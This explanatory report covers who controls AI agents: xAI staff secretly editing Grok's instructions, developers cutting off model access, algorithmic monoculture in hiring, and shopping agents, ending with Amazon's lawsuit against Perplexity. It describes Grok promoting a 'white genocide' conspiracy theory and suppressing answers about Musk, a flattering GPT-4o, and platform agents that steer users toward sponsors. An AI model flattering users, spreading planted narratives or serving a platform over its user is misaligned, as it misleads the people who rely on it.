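At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at Elon Musk's xAI changed the hidden instructions of Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. An employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted in Newsday (2025). For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives as its first example Grok's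 reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the employee had bypassed the company's review process for such changes. xAI reversed the edit and promised further checks. It also began publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could review each change, according to IT-Online.

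It was the second such incident in three months. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an earlier unapproved edit had briefly stopped Grok from answering that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

Here somebody did choose the outcome, which is the plainest form of concentration, but xAI says that person had no authority to do so. The "developer" who decides what an agent does may be the company's management, a team that sets reward signals or one employee with access to the right file. A company's rules about who can change its agents may therefore matter as much as its market share.

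This edit was crude enough for anybody on X to notice. A subtler one, such as an instruction to favour certain sources on certain topics, could have lasted much longer. Publishing the instructions makes such edits easier to find, if the published text is the one in use, but does not reveal changes made through training.

Both incidents happened in the developers' own products. An edit to the instructions for Grok's replies on X wouldn't automatically affect another company's product that uses the same model, because that product has its own instructions. But a change in training affects every product that moves to the new version of the model.

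### OpenAI withdraws its models from Cursor, then relents

Control over access matters most to companies that build on someone else's model. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, lets programmers choose between models from several developers. In August 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including its forthcoming Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that Musk's businesses had broken its terms before and that it could not be confident they would keep to them now. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

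OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stricter protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

The programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in either decision, but they did have alternatives. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan, which made OpenAI's threat weaker than it looked. A small company with no model of its own would have been in a worse position.

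Other developers have used the same power. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI's engineers from using Claude through Cursor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* links this to Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic has also blocked outside tools that imitated its Claude Code program to get cheaper access, so it controls which products get its lower prices. Developers can lose control of access too. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* describes a US government order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

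### Rivals, falling prices and open-weight models

Customers do move between developers, so none of the three has a secure position. In the survey SaaStr reports, the share of firms using Claude rose from 21% to 48% in twelve months, and Gemini's rose from 27% to 40%. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of the US business market fell from half in 2023 to just over a quarter in 2025.

Fast-falling prices also suggest strong competition. Some of the fall comes from better technology, but a monopolist would have less reason to pass the savings on.

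Competition is best at correcting faults that customers can see. A company notices a high bill or an unfinished task, but it is much less likely to notice that an agent is slightly too cautious with everybody's money, as in the example of the million savers. Competition can even make a fault worse. People who tried the flattering GPT-4o seemed to like it, and a developer competing for users has a reason to give them what they like.

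Changing suppliers also doesn't give decisions back to the people who used to make them. In the earlier example of a bank where six of nine loan officers follow model A, replacing A with model B would move the six votes to B and leave the other three officers no better off. The bank would gain some bargaining power, because it could threaten to leave unless A's developer changed the model. This helps less if the available models tend to make the same mistakes.

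An open-weight model changes the relationship more, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and others can run and alter the model on their own computers. Nobody outside the organization running a copy can then edit its instructions, cut off access or retire the version in use. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones, and Epoch AI thinks demand for them may be surging. A bank's own copy still has the dispositions its developer trained into it, unless the bank has the skill and computing power to retrain it. The control that the developer loses goes to the bank, and the bank's borrowers have no more say than before.

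Developers of open-weight models need chips as well. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the American start-up Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month, from July 2026 through 2029, for computing power in one of SpaceX's data centres. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, only two weeks more than OpenAI gave Cursor.

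### What it costs to switch

According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, companies that built services on AI models told the CMA in 2023 that switching models was relatively easy. The CMA was not sure it would stay easy. A company that uses a model to summarise documents can send the same documents to a different model and compare the results. A company that switches the model behind an agent has more to move, including the agent's connections to other software, its permissions and instructions that staff have adjusted to suit one model.

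Common standards reduce some of the work of switching to another model. Twenty of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied support the Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting agents to tools, so a company may not have to rebuild those connections. It still has to test the agent again, because a new model can behave differently with the same tools and instructions, and there is more to test when the agent does more of the company's work. Published tests won't help much, since only four of the 30 products come with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

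Losing access to a model can hurt even an AI developer. When xAI lost access to Claude, its co-founder Tony Wu told staff, "We will take a hit on productivity", but added that the loss would push the company to develop its own coding tools and models. Few of Anthropic's other customers could do the same.

The option to switch models mostly protects deployers, especially the larger ones. Nine of the 30 products explicitly let users choose between models from different providers. A business that uses HubSpot's Breeze has to give it up to avoid OpenAI's models. The people who deal with that business can't choose the model at all, and may not know they are talking to an agent.

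### What competition authorities have done

Regulators first looked at the ties between large technology companies and model developers. British and EU authorities reviewed several partnerships and cleared all of them without conditions, according to a July 2026 overview by Malloch, Green and Rudra of the law firm Linklaters. Since then the authorities have paid more attention to whether rival assistants can reach users.

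In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates terms that had shut them out. It was only the second time since 2004 that the Commission had imposed such interim measures. In July it adopted two decisions about Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. One, set out in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, requires Google to open 11 features of its Android phone software to other companies' AI services free of charge by July 2027. The other requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data with competing search engines and chatbots by January 2027. The European Commission (2026) expects the measures to help smaller competitors and give citizens a choice.

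The Commission's final Android decision may give less choice than it first intended. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the decision with the April draft and finds that rivals now need certification, under a scheme Google administers, to use five of the features. In Britain, the CMA is investigating whether to place Microsoft's business software under special rules, partly over concerns about whether competing AI products can connect to it. In July, the French authority published an opinion on AI agents recommending the use of existing law before writing new rules.

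These measures could matter a lot to people who use whichever assistant comes with their phone. They do less for a company that wants to move an agent from one model to another, and they leave developers free to decide how their models behave. Competition law mainly concerns companies that shut out rivals or exploit customers, and an update like the one to GPT-4o would probably not count as either.

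The EU's rules on cloud services come closer to addressing the problem of switching. As The Next Web explains, since September 2025 customers have been able to leave a provider with two months' notice and move their data and software within 30 days, and from January 2027 the provider can't charge them for switching. No authority or court has yet ruled on whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules protect customers who want to leave, not those whose supplier wants to stop serving them, as Cursor's did. European programmers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor were protected only by the notice period in the two companies' contract.

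## Employers that screen applicants with the same or similar models

Changing suppliers gives an employer little protection if every supplier's model makes the same mistakes. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in hiring, where software already does much of the initial screening. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that more than 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100 used one supplier, HireVue. An applicant rejected at one firm may now face the same software at the next, rather than a different recruiter.

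When many decision-makers, such as employers, rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, the result is called algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose all of it to one pest. But a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unusual shock of that kind.

### A better algorithm can lead to worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can rank applicants with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other firm's recruiters, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

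In a hypothetical example, two of three applicants would do a job equally well and the third would do it badly. Recruiters rank the weak applicant first 20% of the time, second 20% and last 60%. An algorithm never ranks the weak applicant first, but ranks them second 48% of the time. For a single firm, the algorithm is clearly better. It never picks the weak applicant when all three are available. When only the weak applicant and one good one are left, it picks the weak one 24% of the time, compared with 30% for a recruiter.

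If both firms use recruiters, the first hires the weak applicant 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm hires that applicant 30% of the time, which adds 24 percentage points for a total of 44%. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the second name on the list, which is the weak applicant 48% of the time. The hires are worse even though the algorithm is better than a recruiter, because the second firm no longer makes its own assessment of the remaining applicants.

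The firms would still adopt it. This is each firm's chance of hiring the weak applicant, before it knows whether it will go first:

| This firm uses | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 22% | 25% |
| The algorithm | 9.6% | 24% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both firms use it and end up at 24%, when they could have had 22% if both had kept their recruiters.

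Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each list's top applicant is still better, on average, than its second. Second, a firm that hires after another does better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. One standard model of ranking errors always meets both conditions, but in another, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

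The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's realistic examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in a case with two firms the loss is about 4%. They can construct much worse cases, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. In these models, the losses fall on the employers. In the invented case, two of the three applicants get jobs whichever method the firms use.

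### Applicants whom every employer rejects

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom everyone rejects by the share expected if the rejections were unrelated. Suppose the same people apply to two firms, and each firm rejects half of them. Unrelated decisions would leave 25% with two rejections, so if 40% get two rejections, the ratio is 1.6. The researchers divide by the expected share because strict employers will reject many of the same people even if they judge independently.

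The researchers hypothesized that systems built from the same components fail the same people more often. Shared training data reliably had this effect on three datasets. For systems built on the same general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. So although most of the agent products in the earlier survey rely on three model families, two employers that build on the same family won't necessarily reject the same people.

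The 2026 study by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues is the first to observe this among real employers. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, obtained from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the work, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. The models turned down about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

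Of the people in the pymetrics data who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation. Four independent decisions at the average rejection rate would have left about 3% with none. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation, again more than chance would produce. The researchers took the same measurement on data from an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of universal rejection there was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), they said this contrast meant something different was happening in the pymetrics data.

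The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups differ. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs, and the researchers had to decide which invented applications counted as coming from the same person. They also had no independent measure of ability, so some people pymetrics turned down everywhere may have suited none of the jobs. Pymetrics' models were classifiers trained on game results, which differ greatly from today's language models.

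Applying more widely would have helped. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, though. If applicants had kept to jobs connected to the ones they actually chose, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

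### Different companies' models make similar mistakes

Employers could avoid sharing a supplier and still end up with similar decisions, if models from different companies go wrong in the same places. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on three sets of data:

- 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions for a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models
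- 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions for HELM, a Stanford leaderboard
- 20 models from five companies that rated 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job description

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, the models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. For the résumés, the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and found that the models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction.

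Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, so a single firm leaves out 75% of them. If 20 firms judge independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power 20) get no interview. When the firms used a random mix of the 20 language models, about 20% of applicants got none, roughly the same share as with five or six independent firms. If all 20 firms had used the same model for the same job, the share would have stayed at 75%.

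The 0.3% figure comes from firms that rank applicants at random, so it isn't a target. Twenty perfect recruiters filling the same job would all leave out the same 75% of applicants. The simulation shows how much the models agree, and some of that agreement is probably correct.

In a second simulation, each firm hired one person, and the researchers used their own ratings to judge the hires. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each of the five companies. Those models had more errors in common than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

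The newest models in the hiring simulations date from late 2024. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. Each model had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 general pairs, the models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By the paper's formula, the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models would.

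Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a small model's errors and a leading model's was 0.07. An employer that uses a leading model might therefore get a more independent second opinion from a weaker model than from another leading one, though with some loss of accuracy. Judging responses to prompts is a different task from judging résumés, so these numbers may not apply to hiring.

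Some of the agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the questions the models got wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, this method treats it as a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models.

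Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the small open-weight models to measure difficulty. With that adjustment, the average correlation between leading models hardly changed on the general pairs (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set about safety. This is some evidence that the leading models share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty. An applicant whom every model misjudges gets no interview whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the remedy. If a résumé is hard for every kind of model to judge, using a greater variety of models won't help.

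### Do the models' errors spread to people?

Employers could leave the final choice to people, but this restores variety only if those people don't pick up the models' mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that people do this in forecasting, where anyone can check later who was right. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. According to Spiro, the correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

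Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and checked whether the human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had moved slightly, but the truth often lay in the same direction. After allowing for people learning the truth by other means, Spiro detected no effect from the models.

This result is weak evidence about workplaces today. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The "after" forecast was the first one recorded from February 2023 onwards, only about two months after ChatGPT came out. The earlier trial, in which specialists mostly sided with their AI agent on analytical decisions, is probably a better guide to how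 people work with an agent they use for the whole task.

The models may also have learned errors from people's writing, since the human forecasters were already making errors on the same kinds of topic before ChatGPT. This evidence is weak because Spiro had only five topics to compare. If the finding is right, some of the uniformity in AI decisions comes from errors that people were already making.

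### The case that monoculture is mostly harmless

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the critics have exaggerated the danger. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result about the two firms. Their main point is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Rejection by the first firm doesn't shut a person out everywhere, because once that firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of every other firm's list.

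Peng and Garg (2023) had already shown this for a market with many firms in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. If firms judge separately, an applicant needs a good score from only one of them. With enough firms, and as long as very large errors are rare enough, the best applicants almost always get a job. If all firms share one score, some strong applicants miss out and some weaker ones take their places, so employers as a group do worse. But the applicants who pass do better than they would under separate judgments, because every firm makes them an offer and they all get their first choice.

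When employers use the same score, people who can send many applications also lose some of their advantage. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

Hedden and Raghavan add that one algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than the combined effect of many. The pymetrics records partly support this. Researchers used them to find that, for about one in ten of the jobs they could test, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. They could not have found this without records covering many employers. However, pymetrics' own researchers had earlier pooled all the jobs and found no disparity large enough to prompt an investigation under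 American guidelines. The outside researchers could check each job separately only because pymetrics had agreed to share its data, so a single algorithm is easy to audit only if its owner allows it.

Their third argument is that a shared algorithm can keep the benefits of variety if it is an ensemble, which combines many separate evaluations into one. Averaging the evaluations, for example, puts all the available information into every decision. In their simulations, firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary estimate.

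They concede a good deal, however:

- A single ordinary algorithm does worse than many independent ones of the same quality.
- An ensemble may be impractical, since someone would have to collect the judgments of every hiring manager first, and saving that work was the reason for using an algorithm.
- A shared algorithm may explore too little. If it underrates a certain kind of applicant, no firm hires them and no one finds out that it was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection.
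- The argument about a fixed number of jobs fails where one person can take every prize. All the film awards in a year could go to the same actor.

They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people everyone else overlooks. How quickly that happens probably depends on the market. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a freight simulation, the agents' extreme agreement on the first day lasted only under some market rules.

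Employers may also have a cheaper way to get variety than an ensemble. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether one set of training data can produce several accurate models that don't all fail the same person. It can if the failures come from chance in the training process, because repeating some kinds of training gives different results, but not if the data lack the relevant examples. If one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, a random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including none with that background, and every model trained on it may then reject applicants who have it. With a sample of 3,000, the chance falls to 5%.

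### How the critics answer

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both Bommasani studies, is one of the main critics of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan discuss an unpublished paper in which she argues that an applicant has a chance at a job only if a human will consider the application. The number of people who get that consideration can change even if the number of jobs is fixed.

Suppose 20 firms each have one vacancy, receive applications from the same 100 people, and interview 25 of them, for a total of 500 interviews. If the firms share a ranking, the same 25 people get 20 interviews each and the other 75 get none. If the firms choose independently, nearly everyone gets at least one interview, and the average is five. In both cases, the firms hire 20 of the 100 applicants.

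Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They compare applicants to sports teams, which all have a chance at the start of the season even though most won't reach the playoffs. Creel answers that people shut out by a shared system could reasonably object to it if employers could easily exclude fewer people, and she suggests that each firm add some randomness to its screening. They disagree about what employers owe applicants, and more data on hiring won't settle that.

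Critics of shared screening have better evidence on how long exclusion lasts. Pymetrics let applicants take its tests only once every 330 days and reused the results for later applications, so one poor session could count against someone at many employers for most of a year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. But long unemployment can itself make a person harder to employ.

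Peng and Garg's result also partly supports the critics. When employers use the same score, the number of people left without a job stays the same, but those people are more likely to be ones employers would have hired if they had known more about them.

### Uniform decisions that nobody ordered

Before screening software, each employer's recruiters decided whom to interview. Who decides now depends on why the decisions are alike.

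Pymetrics, the supplier, held much of the power. It designed the games and built the models, and a change to either could have affected applicants at many of its 156 clients. The employers kept some control, since they chose which of their workers the model would learn from, decided how much weight to give its recommendations, and could have stopped using it. Applicants had none of this control. But the same people could have failed everywhere without anyone at pymetrics deciding that they should, and the company might not have known until someone linked the results across employers.

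When models from competing developers reject the same person, it is harder to say that any developer has gained control. If OpenAI retrained GPT to judge that person differently, Claude and Grok would still reject them. The likely causes, such as similar training data and methods, aren't specific to any one company. This is closer to diffusion of power than to concentration, since no one clearly gains the control that recruiters lose.

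It may still be hard to reverse. Each of the two firms adopted the algorithm freely, and each would do worse if it alone went back to using recruiters. They would have to go back together, through an agreement or because a government required it.

A developer could also have a great deal of control over hiring without making firms' decisions uniform. It could train its model to favour different applicants at different firms. No one would then be rejected everywhere, so a measure of outcome homogenisation would not detect the developer's influence. A randomised trial like the one with the specialists would test that influence better.

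## AI agents that buy and negotiate on people's behalf

Shoppers can usually choose their own AI agent, unlike job applicants, who can't choose the software that screens them. If everyone had an agent to compare products, haggle and pay, people who lack the time or knowledge to get a good deal might gain power over the companies they deal with. But the companies that build the agents and the platforms where the agents shop might instead make people's choices for them.

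### What an agent buys when nobody specifies

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to see what agents choose. Each page showed eight products copied from Amazon listings, in two rows of four. They told a model that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to pick a product to suit a typical person. They repeated this for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and shuffled the products' positions each time.

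Different models bought different brands. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold.

The researchers then made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to separate the effect of position from everything else. This table, calculated from their estimates, shows each model's chance of picking a product in a given position if all eight products were identical. A shopper who ignored position would pick each one 12.5% of the time.

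| Model | Top row, first | Top row, second | Top row, third | Top row, fourth | Bottom right corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 12% |

Probably no one at Anthropic wanted Claude to prefer the middle of the top row, so this looks like diffusion. But other companies can exploit this preference. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, and the platform decides which products go at the top.

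The platform's own recommendation, an "Overall Pick" label, raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label cut it to 8% or 9%. Sellers also had some influence. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description, its market share rose by three to six percentage points on average, though the effect was clear in only a quarter of cases.

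People also favour products that appear first or carry an endorsement, and Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they can't say that agents are more biased than people. But everyone who uses the same model gets an agent with the same biases, and a developer can change those biases for all of them at once. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash made it favour the top row instead of the bottom, which moved sales between products that had not changed.

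Users can regain some control over what an agent chooses by giving it instructions. When the researchers told agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to it and gave less weight to the platform's endorsement. Telling them to ignore a product's position made little difference. The three models tested are now well behind the leading ones, and newer models may shop better. In the study, newer models were already less likely to miss the cheaper of two otherwise identical products.

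### When the sellers have agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with agents acting for both buyers and sellers. In one version, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants that served particular dishes and had amenities such as outdoor seating. Agents for 300 restaurants answered their questions and made offers. An order had value to the customer only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

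When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best total gain possible. When the agents had to search for themselves, longer lists of results led to worse choices. Increasing the results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

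Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave reply speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offer quality. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

These experiments measured choices in markets where prices and stock didn't respond to those choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the freight simulation from July 2026, let the market react. Fifty agents, built on smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each acted for a company with goods to send. On each of 30 simulated days, every agent ranked three carriers. The platform offered the load to the first choice, then to the second if the first was full, and then to the third. If all three were full, the goods weren't shipped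 that day and the company paid for the delay. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn work away, and customers left reviews.

The companies had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, but their agents mostly chose the same few carriers. In the standard version, GPT agents saw all 20 carriers, and on the first day the three most popular received 79% of first choices on average. The favourite received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Agents built on Claude and Gemini had the same favourite when given the same set of carriers.

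But the favourite couldn't carry everyone's goods. In one run its price hit the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Its former customers tried cheaper carriers, including some with no reviews. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had settled at a little over 40%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random.

When the researchers made prices rise more slowly, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share. So capacity limits broke up the concentration, and prices affected how quickly. The correction raised the companies' average price by about 80% and halved their gains from trade. Sellers of software or films have no comparable limit on how many customers they can serve, so agents' agreement on a favourite might last longer in those markets.

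The study concludes that the platform's rules matter more than the choice of model. Its best evidence is that showing agents how much room each carrier had left that day reduced the top three's final share to 29% and doubled the companies' gains. Mixing agents from the three developers had no clear effect, which makes sense if they all start with the same favourite.

The results for individual models fit this conclusion less well. When agents saw all 20 carriers, the top three's final share was a little over 40% with GPT and 51% with Gemini. With Claude, it never went above 31%, however many carriers the agents saw. Moving every company from GPT to Claude would have spread demand about as much as showing the remaining capacity did. All fifty agents also had nearly identical instructions, so they probably agreed more than the agents of fifty real companies would.

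The platform still had a great deal of power, because it decided how many carriers each agent could see. With GPT, concentration stayed low for lists of up to ten carriers and rose steeply between ten and 15, largely because more agents saw the favourite carrier when lists were longer. This agenda control let the platform reshape the whole market by changing the length of a list, even though each company kept its own agent and priorities.

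### Platform agents and agent advocates

The agents in these experiments were meant to serve their users, but in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that many real agents will serve somebody else. They use the term "platform agents" for agents controlled by platform companies, or by companies that want to become platforms, and designed to serve those companies' interests. Such an agent could steer a shopper towards the company's own products or towards sellers that pay the company.

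Online platforms already do this, but shoppers can look elsewhere. People who have handed their shopping to an agent will check less themselves. They may also find it hard to switch, because an agent that has learned their habits over several years will serve them better than a new one.

The alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user. Kapoor and colleagues compare the two roles to a lawyer, who should represent one side, and a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between both. An advocate might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what happens to their data. To make advocates widely available, the proposal requires:

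- capable open-weight models that platforms don't own, so that a change in one company's strategy can't turn an agent against its users
- affordable computing power, since a good agent may be too demanding for a personal device
- credentials that identify an agent's abilities and the person or company that answers for it
- shared protocols that let agents from different companies communicate
- clearinghouses that watch transactions for fraud and collusion and offer redress when something goes wrong
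- competition rules that stop platforms from shutting agents out, and data rights that let users take their information to a new agent

Independent models may be the hardest part. Many of the leading open-weight models come from companies that run platforms, such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, and a licence can forbid uses that threaten the owner's business. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public models instead. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts by building advocates could later switch to platform agents.

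An advocate could be completely faithful to its user and still favour products in the middle of the top row, if the developer's model it is built on does. Advocates would take power from platforms, but whoever trains the underlying model would keep some of that power.

### Whose agent may shop on Amazon?

A platform can stop an AI agent from acting for a customer by blocking its access. Amazon has been trying to block Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

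Amazon also complained of security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The mock-shop experiment gives this some support, since the "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to choose a product. Amazon also has a competing interest because it owns a shopping agent. Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026) describes Amazon's argument that its agent is different from Perplexity's.

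In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the ban about a week later, according to Law360, and overturned it on 4 August.

The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the appeals court decided that the customer accesses Amazon and that Perplexity's Comet is only a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken that law. The judges declined to set general rules for AI agents and, in a footnote, left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

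That footnote matters to customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out in comments on McCarthy's article that if Perplexity isn't responsible, Amazon might bring claims against the people who use Comet. He also sees a trade-off in the case, because websites need some power to keep out hostile software but tend to claim too much.

On 10 September, the appeals court refused another request from Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

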